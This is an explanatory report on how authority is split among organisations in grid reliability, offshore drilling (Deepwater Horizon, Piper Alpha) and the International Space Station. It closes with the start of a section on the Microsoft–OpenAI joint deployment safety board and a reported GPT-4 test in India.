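The Task Force made 46 recommendations, and its first was to make the reliability rules mandatory, with penalties for companies that broke them. Congress did this in the Energy Policy Act of 2005, which added section 215 to the Federal Power Act. According to a later NERC petition, FERC certified NERC under that section on 20 July 2006 as the organisation responsible for electric reliability. NERC still drafts the standards, but they become legally binding on the companies once FERC approves them.

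The new system also had to settle who was responsible for what. NERC had listed sixteen functions involved in running a grid, from balancing supply and demand to owning a power station, and planned to identify one organisation responsible for each function in every part of the continent. It believed the grid could stay reliable under almost any division of the work, as long as some organisation was responsible for each function and followed the rules. The industry broadly but cautiously supported the plan, and regulators had not taken a position. The Task Force asked FERC and the Canadian authorities to review it, and warned that having many small control areas, some of which companies kept for commercial advantage, created more boundaries to coordinate across.

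Coordinators gained duties as well as powers. FERC's *Mandatory Reliability Standards for Interconnection Reliability Operating Limits* (2011) approved standards that require a coordinator to have the data it needs to assess its area. It must also act promptly to prevent or reduce any breach of the limits that protect the wider grid from instability and cascading failure. Under these standards, a coordinator that treated itself mainly as an adviser, as MISO could in 2003, would be breaking the law.

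### The limited right to refuse

The central rule, in NERC's *Standard IRO-001-4 Reliability Coordination*, requires four kinds of organisation to comply with their coordinator's operating instructions: those that run transmission lines, balance supply and demand, run generators or distribute power to customers. The duty applies to real-time and same-day operations, and NERC rates a breach as high risk. Québec and British Columbia have adopted the same standard.

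A company may refuse an instruction that it cannot physically carry out or that would violate safety, equipment, regulatory or statutory requirements. The company is likely to know more about all of these matters than the coordinator does. For example, a generator's operator knows that a turbine is under repair, and a distributor may know that a crew is working on the line that the coordinator wants to energise.

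The rule does not let a company refuse an order because of disagreement with the coordinator's diagnosis, the cost of complying, or the anger of customers. If MISO had ordered FirstEnergy to shed load at 15:45 under this rule, FirstEnergy could not have used the lack of alarms on its screens as a reason to refuse. It could have validly refused because it had no means of disconnecting 1,500 MW in ten minutes. The rule works only if companies build in advance the equipment needed to carry out such orders.

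A company that cannot carry out an instruction must inform its coordinator, who can then look for another way to relieve the grid. The company does not need the coordinator's permission to refuse, so one that is merely unwilling could claim a risk to its equipment. NERC lists operator logs, voice recordings and transcripts among the evidence used afterwards to judge whether a company complied. A company that refused must also be able to produce the safety, equipment or legal requirement it relied on. At the time, the coordinator therefore decides what the grid needs, but the company decides whether its own part can safely provide it.

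A company owes this duty to its own coordinator, so it would not have resolved a dispute between MISO and PJM. NERC's *IRO-014-3* covers disputes between coordinators. If they disagree about whether an emergency exists, those affected must carry out the plan of the one that identified it, with similar exceptions for safety, equipment and law. At 15:56 on the day of the blackout, PJM believed that Sammis–Star was past its emergency limit. Under this rule, PJM could have drawn up a plan and MISO would have had to follow it, despite their conflicting readings.

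The rule favours whoever raises the alarm, so a mistaken coordinator can force its neighbours into unnecessary action. A coordinator must also help another that asks, if it can, but only once the one asking has put its own emergency procedures into effect. This condition reduces the temptation to pass a local problem on to neighbours.

### The Iberian blackout of 2025

Spain and Portugal lost all power on 28 April 2025. The trade publication Digital Substation reports that Spain lost 25,638 MW and Portugal 5,900 MW in a cascade that took about 90 seconds. Restoring supply took 16 hours in Spain and 12 in Portugal.

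Red Eléctrica operates the transmission system for all of mainland Spain, whereas Ohio was divided among several control areas. Spain's blackout is therefore a useful test of how much a single operator can do when other companies own the generators.

A panel of 49 experts convened by ENTSO-E, Europe's association of grid operators, found no single cause in its final report of 20 March 2026. The report lists oscillations, gaps in voltage and reactive power control, differing voltage regulation practices, and generators in Spain that rapidly reduced their output or disconnected (ENTSO-E, 2026). Reactive power is the part of the supply that sustains the magnetic and electric fields in equipment. Too little lowers the voltage and too much raises it. Because reactive power does not travel far, plants near the problem have to supply or absorb it. Science Media Centre Spain's *Final blackout report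 by European operators* describes rapid rises in voltage followed by cascading disconnections of generators.

The parties disagreed about who was at fault. In June 2025 the Spanish government faulted Red Eléctrica for scheduling too little generation that could control voltage, and conventional power stations for absorbing less reactive power than they should have. Red Eléctrica blamed the power stations, while Aelec, the association of the large electricity companies, blamed Red Eléctrica's planning. The final report did not end the argument. PV Tech's *Combination of voltage and oscillation caused Iberian blackout, says ENTSO-E report* notes that Red Eléctrica, which had a member on the panel, again denied wrongdoing. ENTSO-E's president, Damián Cortinas, told reporters that the problem was voltage control, not renewable energy.

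Red Eléctrica and the power stations could each be partly right, because an operator may schedule too few plants and those plants may also underperform. Their dispute is more about preparation and standing duties than about who was entitled to give orders once the voltage began to rise. An obligation to obey would have helped little then, because 90 seconds is hardly enough for one telephone call, let alone for an operator to diagnose the fault, choose a remedy and instruct dozens of plants. Disconnecting customers, the Ohio remedy, could also have made the problem worse, because it relieves overloaded lines and supports a falling voltage, whereas the voltage in Spain was too high.

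### What binding instructions depend on

A coordinator first needs a measure of danger that the companies have accepted in advance. Under the N-1 criterion, FirstEnergy was in breach at 15:05, before any line was overloaded, whether or not its operators felt the day was unusual. Without such a measure, each instruction to disconnect paying customers would begin with an argument over whether the danger was real. The Iberian case also shows that the measure has to cover the right hazard, and that companies must regulate voltage in compatible ways.

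The legal mandate has to cover every company whose equipment matters. MISO's agreement with its members was of little use against companies that had not signed it, and a company that expects to bear the cost of following an instruction has a reason not to sign.

Live data is probably the hardest of the three to maintain, because it can fail without anyone noticing. FirstEnergy's computers sent MISO good data all afternoon, but MISO could not use it to work out the state of the grid. After the blackout, NERC required MISO to run its analysis at least every ten minutes and to have a backup for every critical function. The Task Force added that computer staff should not change the effectiveness of these tools without the operators' knowledge and consent.

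Even with all three, a human coordinator needs time to act. In Ohio, an hour passed between the first major line failure and the cascade. If a grid can collapse in a minute and a half, the coordinator has to use its authority earlier, by deciding which plants must be running and what their automatic controls will do.

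## Deepwater Horizon, 2010: split command and the rule that one person must be named

The companies on the Deepwater Horizon drilling rig worked on the same deck, unlike FirstEnergy and MISO, which had separate control rooms. At about 21:50 on 20 April 2010, oil and gas from BP's Macondo well shot up onto the rig, some 40 miles off Louisiana, and exploded. Eleven people died and 115 escaped. The rig sank two days later and the well leaked for 87 days. The U.S. Coast Guard's *Report of Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Explosion, Fire, Sinking* (2011) calls the oil spill the largest in US history.

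Earlier that evening, employees of two companies had wrongly concluded from a pressure test that the well was sealed. After the explosions, senior officers, all from one company, disagreed about who could order the rig to disconnect from the well.

### Who was in charge of what

As the well's operator, BP was ultimately responsible for safe operations, according to the *Report Regarding the Causes of the April 20, 2010 Macondo Well Blowout* (2011) by BOEMRE, the federal agency that then regulated offshore drilling. BP designed the well, planned the work and kept two well site leaders on the rig to direct it. Transocean owned the rig and supplied the crews that steered it, maintained it and drilled the well. Halliburton cemented the well and, through its subsidiary Sperry Sun, did some of the monitoring.

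Transocean had also divided command of the rig between two of its own employees. The Deepwater Horizon was a ship as well as a drilling platform, held over the well by computer-controlled thrusters instead of anchors. The master, or captain, was in charge while the rig was under way and in any emergency, and the offshore installation manager was in charge while it was drilling. The Maritime Administrator of the Republic of the Marshall Islands, where the rig was registered, describes this arrangement in its *Deepwater Horizon Marine Casualty Investigation Report* (2011).

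Both the master and the installation manager had authority during a blowout, an uncontrolled release of oil and gas from a well. The rig's operations manual classed a blowout as an emergency, so the master had overall command. But the manuals also put the installation manager in charge of bringing the well back under control. The decision to abandon the rig belonged to the master. The decision to disconnect from the well was harder to assign, because disconnecting was a way to both control the well and save the rig.

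The officers disagreed about whether the rig was under way that night. The two on watch on the bridge testified that it was, because its thrusters were holding it in position, while the master and the installation manager testified that it was not, because it was attached to the well. The National Academy of Engineering and National Research Council's *Macondo Well Deepwater Horizon Blowout* (2012) found that this uncertainty added to the confusion on the bridge.

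According to the trade publication Professional Mariner, the Coast Guard traced the split command to a "clerical error" by the Marshall Islands, which had listed the rig as a self-propelled unit instead of a dynamically positioned vessel. In the Coast Guard's view, that listing allowed Transocean to adopt a dual command structure.

### Reading the pressure test

On 20 April the crew was preparing to leave the well, with cement near the bottom holding back the oil and gas. Heavy drilling mud was also holding them back, but the crew was about to replace much of it with lighter seawater. A negative pressure test imitates that change. The crew lowers the pressure inside the well and watches for fluid coming in from the surrounding rock. If fluid flows or the pressure builds up again, the cement may be leaking.

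Regulators did not require this test in 2010 and had not specified how to do it. BOEMRE found that neither BP nor Transocean had a standard procedure. Two days before the test, the BP drilling engineer Brian Morel wrote to John Guide, who led BP's team for the well, that everyone on the team had given him a different opinion. The two agreed by email on a simpler version, which replaced the procedure the regulator had approved on 16 April.

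The installation manager, Jimmy Harrell, testified that the first plan he saw contained no negative test and that he insisted on one as his own policy. One witness described a disagreement about the plan at a meeting that morning, which Harrell denied. The test went ahead, but the only instruction for evaluating it was to check that nothing flowed from the well. BOEMRE describes no instruction about what to do if the pressures differed or who would judge the result.

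The crew could read the pressure in both the drill pipe and the kill line. The kill line is a separate pipe that runs from the rig's pumps to the blowout preventer, the stack of valves on the seabed that can close the well. Both pipes led into the same space, so their pressures should have matched. At about 17:05, the kill line read zero, while the drill pipe read 1,250 pounds per square inch (psi).

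BP's two well site leaders, Robert Kaluza and Donald Vidrine, discussed this with the drillers on the drill floor. Harrell and the senior toolpusher, who supervised the drilling crew, broke off a tour for visiting executives and joined them. The group had also noticed mud leaking down past a rubber seal in the blowout preventer. Harrell had the crew tighten the seal, which stopped the leak, and the group decided to test again.

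The explanation that prevailed was a "bladder effect", in which heavy mud above the rubber seal supposedly pressed down on it and raised the pressure below. According to Kaluza, the idea came from Jason Anderson, a Transocean assistant toolpusher, who told the others that it happened every time. Anderson died in the explosions, so investigators could not ask him about it. Kaluza defended the theory in an email five days after the accident. BOEMRE calls it unfounded. The theory also fails to explain the readings, because extra pressure below the seal should have appeared in both pipes.

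The Marshall Islands Maritime Administrator reports that BP's representatives decided to watch the kill line instead of the drill pipe for the second test. The approved plan had specified the kill line. Nothing flowed from it for at least half an hour, although the pressure on the drill pipe was now 1,400 psi. Shortly before 20:00, the crew and BP's well site leaders accepted the test as successful. BP's investigators later suggested that the kill line might have been blocked by a thick fluid that the crew had mixed from leftover materials and pumped into the well that afternoon.

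Several people had responsibilities related to this decision. BP's well control manual made the well site leader responsible for supervising well control procedures. It gave the senior contractor representative overall responsibility for actions on the rig, and made the toolpusher responsible for carrying out a well control operation. BP's policy also called for a document that linked its procedures to the contractor's and made clear who was responsible for what. The two companies had written one, but it left out well control.

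BOEMRE blamed BP and Transocean collectively for the misreading. Both did take part, but the shared blame also reflects the fact that no one was supposed to have the final say. BP had also not told Transocean how far its recent decisions had increased the risk that the cement would fail, so Transocean's staff had less reason to distrust a reassuring explanation.

Harrell eventually signed off the test, but others had already acted on the decision to accept it. The subsea supervisor, Christopher Pleasant, brought him the papers at about 21:30, when the crew had been replacing mud with seawater for more than an hour.

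A BP engineer ashore came close to reversing the decision to accept the pressure test. At 20:52 Vidrine telephoned Mark Hafle in Houston about a different test and mentioned the readings. Hafle answered that a test with pressure on the drill pipe and none on the kill line could not be successful, and he suggested checking for trapped pressure or a wrongly set valve. Vidrine replied that he was fully satisfied. Hafle could have checked the rig's live data from his desk but did not, and BOEMRE concluded that he apparently accepted Vidrine's explanation. The Marshall Islands Maritime Administrator dates the loss of well control to about the same minute as the call.

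Hafle's doubts had no effect because nothing in the procedure required anyone to act on them. It would have helped if an unexplained pressure difference had counted as a failed test by default. The crew would then have had to flush the pipes and start again, however persuasive Anderson or Vidrine was. That would have taken some rig time. Instead, the person with doubts had to prove that something was wrong.

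### Disconnecting the rig

The emergency disconnect system was designed to do two things at the press of a single button. It would first close blades across the well, cutting the drill pipe and sealing the hole. It would then release the riser, the long pipe between the rig and the seabed, so that the rig could move away. This is the intended response to an uncontrolled blowout on a dynamically positioned rig, since shutting down every engine would also stop the thrusters that hold the rig in place.

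Transocean's emergency manual for well control gave the master no defined part in this decision, although he was in command during emergencies. BOEMRE thought the drilling crew would usually be better placed to judge, and an expert witness, Captain Carl Smith, testified that as master he would rely on the people on the drill floor. But the fire started on the drill floor, and the decision ended up with the people on the bridge. The accounts of what happened there differ in both type and content.

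| Source | Kind of evidence | Account |
|---|---|---|
| Pleasant, subsea supervisor | Testimony | He announced that he was disconnecting, did not need the master's authorisation, and saw no hydraulic pressure afterwards |
| Harrell, installation manager | Testimony | He reached the bridge after the distress call and ordered Pleasant to disconnect |
| U.S. Coast Guard | Official finding | The master asked Harrell for permission and received it, but Pleasant had already tried |
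| Marshall Islands Maritime Administrator | Official finding | There was confusion about authority, but no indication that it caused the casualty |
| National Academy of Engineering and National Research Council | Finding of an expert committee | Confusion about command may have impaired a timely disconnection |
| Professional Mariner | Press account | The unclear chain of command may have delayed the disconnection |

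According to the Coast Guard, the master commanded in emergencies, but he asked permission from a man who had no such authority. Yet the crew members who later testified said the master was in charge during an emergency. They seem to have known the general rule but not whether it covered this button. The drilling and marine crews had also had little practice together, because the drilling crew's work kept it from joining the marine crew's fire and abandonment drills.

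Pleasant believed he needed nobody's authorisation, so the discussion did not delay him. He pressed the button while the others were still talking. The panel lit up as if the system were working, but he determined that the signal had never left the panel, and the rig stayed attached to the well.

This helps explain why the official reports differ. The explosions had probably disabled the system by the time the officers were discussing permission, so a quicker order would probably have changed nothing. An earlier attempt to disconnect might have worked. The drilling crew noticed the flow at about 21:42 and began closing the blowout preventer a minute later. The bridge felt a jolt and received its first gas alarms at about 21:48, and the rig's data transmission stopped a minute or two after that. The drill floor therefore had about six minutes more warning than the bridge. BOEMRE found no evidence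 that anyone tried to disconnect from the driller's panel.

The Marshall Islands had some interest in finding the confusion harmless, since the Coast Guard blamed the split command on the country's registration of the rig. Even so, a clearer chain of command on the bridge would probably not have saved the rig that night. The drill floor would also have needed instructions in advance to disconnect without asking anyone.

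### Piper Alpha, 1988

The officers on the Deepwater Horizon could argue face to face, but when fire broke out on the Piper Alpha platform in the British North Sea on 6 July 1988, some of the people who could have limited it were on other platforms. Pipelines connected Piper Alpha to Claymore, another Occidental platform, and to Tartan, which Texaco operated. After the first explosion, Claymore and Tartan kept producing oil, which maintained the pressure in the shared pipeline system, so oil flowed back to Piper Alpha and fed the fire. The heat then burst the gas pipeline from Tartan, and the fire became far larger. The disaster killed 167 people.

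The explosion had cut Piper Alpha's communications, so the managers of the other two platforms did not know how bad the fire was. Stopping production was also expensive, and Claymore's manager consulted Occidental's staff ashore before doing so. British law already made each installation's manager generally responsible for safety aboard, but it did not specify when a fire on another platform required him to shut down his own. In 1990, Lord Cullen's public inquiry concluded that both managers were ill-prepared for an emergency on a platform connected to theirs. It recommended that operators have procedures for shutting down one installation when another on the same pipeline is in trouble.

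### Anyone may stop, one person may restart

In 2013 the Bureau of Safety and Environmental Enforcement, which had taken over regulating offshore safety in the United States, adopted a rule that addresses both doubtful operations and divided command. The rule (30 CFR 250.1930 to 250.1933) requires operators to include two kinds of authority in their safety programmes.

Under stop-work authority, everyone on the facility, including contractors' employees, has the right and the responsibility to stop work, or to refuse a task, that creates an imminent risk of death, serious injury or significant harm to the environment. The operator has to protect them from reprisals. Anyone told to stop must comply immediately, and the person in charge of the work must see that it stops safely and in an orderly way.

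One named person holds ultimate work authority, and everyone aboard must know who that is at all times, including when the role passes to someone else. If several facilities are attached to each other or working close together, the operator must name one person with authority over the entire operation. This would cover a mobile rig working alongside a production platform, whoever owned them. In an emergency, the named person may take whatever action they judge most effective.

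After a stop, work may resume only when the person with ultimate work authority determines that the danger does not exist or has passed. Someone must record the decision in writing as soon as practicable. The remaining sections require operators to consult employees about the safety programme and to give everyone a way to report unsafe conditions.

Stopping work and restarting it require different knowledge. A mechanic who finds a disabled gas alarm knows enough to halt the job next to it. Restarting the job requires knowing that the alarm works again and that no other hazard has appeared, and a worker in one part of a rig rarely knows that. Stopping is also more urgent, because a warning that waits for a manager's approval may come too late, while a delayed restart usually costs only money. Giving more people the right to stop work will lead to more mistaken stops, but having a single person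 who can end them promptly limits the damage.

Giving only one person the power to restart work also prevents the companies from undoing each other's decisions. Suppose a Halliburton cementer stops a job, a Transocean driller restarts it and a BP well site leader stops it again. Each could be following his own employer's safety policy. If one person is named for the whole operation, the three can still disagree, but they know who has to settle it.

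The rule has some weaknesses. The worker who stopped the job has no say in whether it restarts, and the person who decides may work for a company that loses money every hour the job is stopped. Stopping is also not always the safe choice. When the Deepwater Horizon was burning, somebody had to press a button, an action closer to the emergency power of the person in charge than to a worker's right to stop.

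The rule also does not specify who judges a pressure test. It assigns someone to decide on restarting work after a stop, but nobody at Macondo had stopped work. The crew and the well site leaders believed the test had succeeded, so they would have had no imminent danger to report.

A committee of the National Academy of Engineering and National Research Council recommended that regulators set out the order of authority among the operator's representative, the master and the installation manager, and that command not change during emergencies. The 2013 rule is less strict and allows the role to pass from one person to another as long as everyone knows about it. A handover during a blowout would comply, but it would be difficult to announce over alarms and failing telephones.

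The committee also questioned whether installation managers were qualified for the decisions they had to make. A ship's master typically had a four-year maritime degree or more than three years at sea, followed by years as a junior officer. Someone could become an installation manager with four years in drilling rig jobs such as crane operator or electrician, 14 days as a supervisor and a five-day course on stability.

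The committee proposed an automatic response for cases in which nobody decides in time. If instruments indicated that the well was out of control and the crew did not respond within a suitable interval, the rig should close the blades, disconnect and sound the alarm. This would have covered the six minutes in which the crew on the drill floor knew of the danger and the crew on the bridge did not. It would also sometimes disconnect a rig from a well that was under control, so the instruments would have to be very reliable.

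### Whether workers use the authority

BP, Transocean and Halliburton all had stop-work policies before the Deepwater Horizon accident, and Transocean's told employees they were obliged to interrupt an unsafe operation. Every witness who testified before BOEMRE's panel knew of the authority to stop work. Nobody used it on 20 April, even though two tests gave readings that nobody could properly explain.

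BOEMRE listed the failure to stop work among the contributing causes of the blowout. It also found no evidence that the crew knew of the many anomalies over the previous two days, which makes their failure look less like timidity. The right to stop work is of little use when each person sees only one warning sign. A cementer, for example, may know that one reading is odd without knowing that BP left out a second cement barrier or that pumping the cement went badly.

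A March 2010 audit by Lloyd's Register supports this reading. It found the rig's safety culture robust, largely fair and inclusive, with high levels of mutual trust between the crews. But it also found that workers were not always aware of hazards from their own jobs or from others nearby, and that they "don't know what they don't know". A regulator who asked the crew only whether they knew they could stop work would have found no problem.

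The chief mate, David Young, testified that at about 21:30, some 20 minutes before the explosions, Anderson and the driller were concerned about a pressure difference and expected to need more time to work it out. The riser was by then largely full of seawater. The two men were treating the difference as a problem to investigate. Stop-work policies usually depend on someone recognising a danger, and an experienced crew that is still looking for an explanation may not think it is in danger.

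Money may also have discouraged people from stopping work. Cost-related measures made up 60 percent of the bonus formula for Transocean's rig employees, and safety made up 20 percent. Twelve of the 13 BP performance reviews that BOEMRE examined counted cost savings. On the day of the blowout, when a BP contractor suggested an extra cleaning run before a later operation, Guide replied that they would never know whether his "million dollar flush run" had been needed. BOEMRE did not show that bonuses caused any particular decision that night, but a contractor could reasonably have expected a stop to be unwelcome if it proved unnecessary.

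Contractors also worry about liability, because rules written for operators might be enforced against them. After an explosion killed three workers on another platform in the Gulf of Mexico in 2012, federal prosecutors charged several contractors with breaking offshore safety regulations. The contractors argued that the regulations did not apply to them. In *United States v. Moss* (2017), a federal appeals court agreed that they could not be criminally liable under those regulations.

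The stop-work rule is also addressed to operators, who must extend it to contractors' staff through agreements and training. A driller in Anderson's position would therefore get his right to stop work from BP's safety programme, while Transocean would still pay his wages and set his bonus.

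## The International Space Station: consensus with one partner entitled to decide

The space agencies of the United States, Russia, Europe, Japan and Canada run the International Space Station together. They try to make decisions by consensus, but if they cannot agree in time, NASA, the US agency, is entitled to decide. The partners put this in writing before they launched the first module.

A slow air leak in a Russian module has since tested the arrangement. The crew first detected it in 2019, and in 2026 NASA and Roscosmos, the Russian agency, still disagreed about how to deal with it.

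### Who runs which part

Each of the other partners has its own agreement with NASA. The one relevant to the leak is NASA and the Russian Space Agency's *Memorandum of Understanding* (1998). It makes NASA responsible for managing and coordinating the station overall, while each agency operates and maintains the modules it supplied, at its own expense. NASA's control centre coordinates the whole station, and Moscow's runs the functions specific to the Russian modules.

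The partner that owns a module does not always operate it. NASA supplied the FGB module, which contains engines, guidance equipment and a power supply, but the memorandum makes the Russian agency responsible for launching, operating and maintaining it. Russia both supplied and runs Zvezda, the leaking module. The other partners depend on Zvezda because it can steer the station and raise its orbit.

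The partners share responsibility for safety. NASA must certify that the whole station is safe, including its individual modules, and Roscosmos must certify its own segment. NASA therefore has a duty to judge the condition of a module that Roscosmos maintains. The memorandum also requires each partner to give the others the safety information they need for their reviews.

### The chairman's power and its limits

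Representatives of the five agencies sit on the Multilateral Coordination Board, which oversees how the partners operate and use the station. Two panels below it, one for operations and one for users, also work by consensus and pass any disagreement they cannot resolve up to the board. NASA's representative chairs the board. If its members cannot agree on a specific issue "within the time required, the Chairman is authorized to take decisions".

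The clause covers technical and programme matters within the board's remit. If a disagreement is mainly about something else, such as politics, the chairman cannot settle it and the partners must consult one another. He also cannot alter rights that the memorandum gives a partner.

The most important limit is that a partner that objects, even to a technical decision, may ask for consultations and has the right "not to proceed with implementation of a decision" for its own modules until the consultations end. Officials chosen by the agencies' heads consult first, followed by the heads themselves. If the heads cannot settle the dispute either, it passes to the procedures in the treaty between the governments. The memorandum sets no deadline for any of these stages.

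Another article seems to contradict the right to hold back, because it keeps decisions in force during a dispute unless NASA and the Russian agency agree otherwise. The two provisions are compatible if the right is an exception to this rule, so that a decision takes effect everywhere except on the objecting partner's modules. Under the memorandum's procedure for disputes about the station's design, the Russian agency may likewise hold back on its own hardware during an appeal while NASA goes ahead on NASA's.

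A station partner is therefore much freer to refuse than an American electricity company. Roscosmos needs only to disagree and ask for consultations, whereas under NERC's rule FirstEnergy could have refused only for safety, equipment or legal reasons, or if it was physically unable to comply.

The wording gives less protection to a partner that wants to work on its module after the chairman has forbidden it, because that partner would be acting against a decision rather than declining to carry one out. NASA therefore seems to have a stronger claim to forbid a risky repair than to order a safe one, although the memorandum does not address the difference and Roscosmos could dispute it.

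A separate article covers emergencies. The partners follow procedures they have agreed in advance or, where none exist, they consult. If they have no time for this or cannot agree in time, NASA makes the decisions necessary to protect the station and its crew. The article contains no right to hold back. It clearly suits a fire or a sudden loss of pressure, but it is harder to apply to a leak that continues for years, because on most days the partners still have time to talk.

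### The leak

The air escapes from a short tunnel, known by its Russian initials PrK, between the main part of Zvezda and a docking port. Cosmonauts use the tunnel to unload Russian Progress cargo ships docked at the port. By the end of 2021 crews had found at least six cracks, which they filled with sealant and covered with plastic film, according to The Insider's *«Роскосмос» законсервирует переходную камеру на модуле «Звезда»* (2026).

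The rates below up to April 2024 come from NTD's *NASA Flags Cracks in International Space Station Tunnel* (2024), and the reduction of about a third later that year comes from *ISS leaks among 50 'areas of concern' for astronaut safety* (2024). The Insider is the source for January 2026, and ETV Bharat's *Air Leak Concerns On Space Station Briefly Prompt Astronauts To Take Shelter* (2026) is the source for June.

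| Date | Air lost, in pounds a day |
|---|---|
| September 2019 | 1.2 |
| February 2024 | 2.4 |
| April 2024 | 3.7 |
| Late September 2024 | About 2.5, after repairs |
| January 2026 | None that NASA could measure |
| Early June 2026 | 2.0 |

At an earlier peak the whole station was losing 1.35 kilograms a day, or about three pounds, which SpaceNews describes as a fivefold increase.

In September 2024, NASA's Office of Inspector General, which audits the agency's programmes, called the cracks and leaks a top safety risk (NASA OIG, 2024). NASA's station managers had already raised the leak to their highest risk level that June, scoring it five out of five for both likelihood and severity, SpaceNews reports. When the audit appeared, NASA played down the concern because repairs had reduced the leak rate.

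The agencies disagreed about why the metal was cracking. According to Portfolio's *Megálljt parancsolt az Egyesült Államok Oroszországnak* (2026), Roscosmos thought the most likely cause was fatigue from tiny, repeated vibrations, while NASA suspected a combination of causes, including air pressure, mechanical stress, stress left in the metal, the properties of the material and its surroundings. They also disagreed about how serious the problem was, according to Antena 3's *Rusia nu a reușit nici după 7 ani să repare scurgerea*.

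The two disagreements are probably connected. If vibration explains the cracks, engineers can look for its source and patch the damage in the meantime. If several causes are acting together, engineers have less reason to expect new cracks to resemble earlier ones.

NASA's agreement to extend the station's life was one of its stronger bargaining points. In an earlier audit, NASA OIG recommended that NASA make sure the risks from the tunnel were identified and reduced before it agreed to an extension. NASA accepted this recommendation only in part. NASA's *2023 Multilateral Coordination Board Joint Statement* (2023) records that by August 2023 the United States had committed to operating the station through 2030. The leak reached its highest rate eight months later.

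### The closed hatch and the bracket

The simplest way to limit the loss of air is to keep the hatch between the tunnel and the rest of Zvezda closed except when cosmonauts need to unload a ship. The crew seem to have been doing something like this by 2026, since Roscosmos said its cosmonauts found two possible leaks while pressurising the tunnel. This compromise let Roscosmos keep using the tunnel and reduced the time the station spent losing air through it.

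Roscosmos could adopt this compromise by itself. NASA could press for it, and the board's chairman could formally order it, but Roscosmos could then ask for consultations and continue as before. NASA's spokesperson similarly said that both agencies were looking for the cause while Roscosmos managed the leak through operating measures and partial repairs.

The compromise came under strain in the first week of June 2026, when Roscosmos detected the higher rate while cosmonauts were working on a cargo ship. On 5 June, Roscosmos prepared to cut a bracket inside the tunnel to reach a suspected leak. NASA warned that this could increase the risk to the structure and directed five of the seven people aboard to shelter in a docked SpaceX Dragon capsule, ready to leave if necessary, while the other two, both cosmonauts, worked on the repair.

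Later that day Roscosmos paused the plan and took more measurements instead. NASA said it strongly supported the postponement. Engadget's *ISS astronauts had to shelter in place in the SpaceX Dragon capsule* (2026) quotes NASA spokesperson Bethany Stevens as looking forward to "a collaborative approach to address the leaks".

This was probably the best case in the dispute for a binding NASA decision, because time was short, the partners disagreed, and NASA thought the repair itself might be dangerous. Yet the reported order went to the five people in the capsule. It moved them to safety but did not require Roscosmos to do anything differently in the tunnel. The reports describe Roscosmos as the one that paused the work, though NASA may have objected forcefully in private.

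The order may also have put pressure on Roscosmos, because sending most of the crew to a lifeboat showed how seriously NASA took the risk and would have made it awkward to go ahead with the cut. But the order protected only the five people in the capsule, not the station or the two people in the tunnel.

### The reported closure

The heads of the two agencies, Jared Isaacman of NASA and Dmitry Bakanov of Roscosmos, met in July 2026. They agreed to operate the station through 2030 and to keep exchanging seats on each other's spacecraft. NASA confirmed that they had also discussed "a PrK resolution", according to *Russia Agrees to ISS Operations, Seat-Swaps, Through 2030* (2026).

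In late October the journalist Anatoly Zak reported that the tunnel would stay closed for good. In *Progress MS-36 first to avoid unload through Zvezda*, he attributes this to a decision by the partners. But Georgy Trishkin, a Russian space analyst, citing unnamed sources, wrote that NASA had pushed Roscosmos into an unpopular decision because of the growing leaks.

Bakanov contradicted these reports on 29 October. According to Kommersant's *Грузовой корабль «Прогресс МС-36» с «Теледроидом» пристыковался к МКС*, he said that the compartment was working as before and that Roscosmos did not plan to mothball it. Neither agency had announced a closure when the first reports appeared.

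The next cargo ship, Progress MS-36, docked on 26 November at another Russian module, Rassvet, which normally receives crewed spacecraft. Zak had expected it to dock at a third module, Poisk. According to Kommersant, cargo ships had alternated strictly between Zvezda and Poisk for five years, and it was Zvezda's turn. The change supports the reports that Roscosmos has stopped unloading through the tunnel, but doesn't show that the hatch will stay closed permanently.

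Bakanov's denial and the reports of a closure could both be accurate. In the arrangement Zak describes, a cargo ship unloads elsewhere, then moves to Zvezda's port with the hatches shut. That port is the best place for raising the orbit because the ship's engines push along the station's main axis from there. Roscosmos would still be using the port, so Bakanov could say that the compartment was still in service.

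The arrangement also helps explain why Roscosmos resisted. Nearly every Progress flight both delivers cargo and corrects the orbit, so most ships would now have to dock twice. Roscosmos has to do the extra work, whereas everyone aboard benefits from the smaller leak.

### A right to decide and control of the equipment

Since 1998 NASA has had the formal right to make the final decision in many technical disputes. But Roscosmos had most of the practical control over the tunnel. Its cosmonauts inspected the cracks and applied the sealant, and it planned the repairs and flew the cargo ships that used the port. The economists Philippe Aghion and Jean Tirole call this a difference between formal and real authority.

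Control of the equipment also affects what the other partner can know. The memorandum gave NASA a right to safety information, and NASA could measure how much air the station was losing. But in June 2026 Roscosmos's cosmonauts took the measurements inside the tunnel. A chairman who overruled Roscosmos about the cause of the cracks would have had to rely on evidence that came largely from Roscosmos, and then ask Roscosmos to act on his conclusion.

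The clause may still be useful even though the reports on the leak describe pressure and negotiation and mention no ruling by the chairman. A tie-breaking rule can affect a negotiation without anyone invoking it. Roscosmos knew that if the board failed to agree, NASA could record a decision against it, and Roscosmos would then have to justify holding back. NASA knew that such a decision might change nothing inside Zvezda. Both therefore had a reason to settle, so the clause might be effective even if it is rarely used.

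But a clause with no influence would also hardly ever be used. The terms of the settlement are slightly better evidence. If Zak and Trishkin are right, the partners ended up close to what NASA wanted, although Roscosmos controlled the tunnel and had to change how it flew its cargo ships. That suggests NASA had some leverage, but not that the clause provided it. NASA and Roscosmos were also negotiating over the station's future and the exchange of seats, and the leak's return in 2026 had weakened the case for more patching.

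The timing is clearer evidence against the clause. NASA gave the leak its highest risk score in June 2024, and the first reports of a permanent closure came 28 months later. Part of that delay is understandable, because pressure readings in June 2025 suggested that the leak had stopped. But the memorandum did not require the partners to decide while the leak was at its worst.

With a time limit on consultations, an objecting partner could still have held back at first, but after a fixed period it would have had to carry out the chairman's decision or persuade its government to take up the dispute. Russia might have refused to sign on those terms in 1998, and the other partners needed its Zvezda module.

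## Microsoft and OpenAI: a joint safety board between a developer and its platform

Although NASA had the right to decide in the dispute over the leaking module, Roscosmos was in a strong position because it had the hardware. Microsoft was in a similar position with OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, which built its models on Microsoft's computers. Microsoft had also invested billions of dollars in OpenAI and deployed its models under licence in products such as the Bing search engine.

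In 2021 Microsoft and OpenAI set up a joint process, which became known as the Deployment Safety Board, for reviewing powerful models before release. In 2022 Microsoft tested a version of the then-unreleased GPT-4 on Bing users in India. Journalists and former OpenAI employees have since reported that the board had not cleared the test.

### What the board reviewed

Microsoft (2023) described the board in two paragraphs of a statement for that year's AI Safety Summit in Britain. The companies had together defined capability thresholds, which are levels of ability that trigger a review. The review included finding out what the model could do, and came before the model's first release or its "downstream deployment", which presumably means its use in products and by customers.

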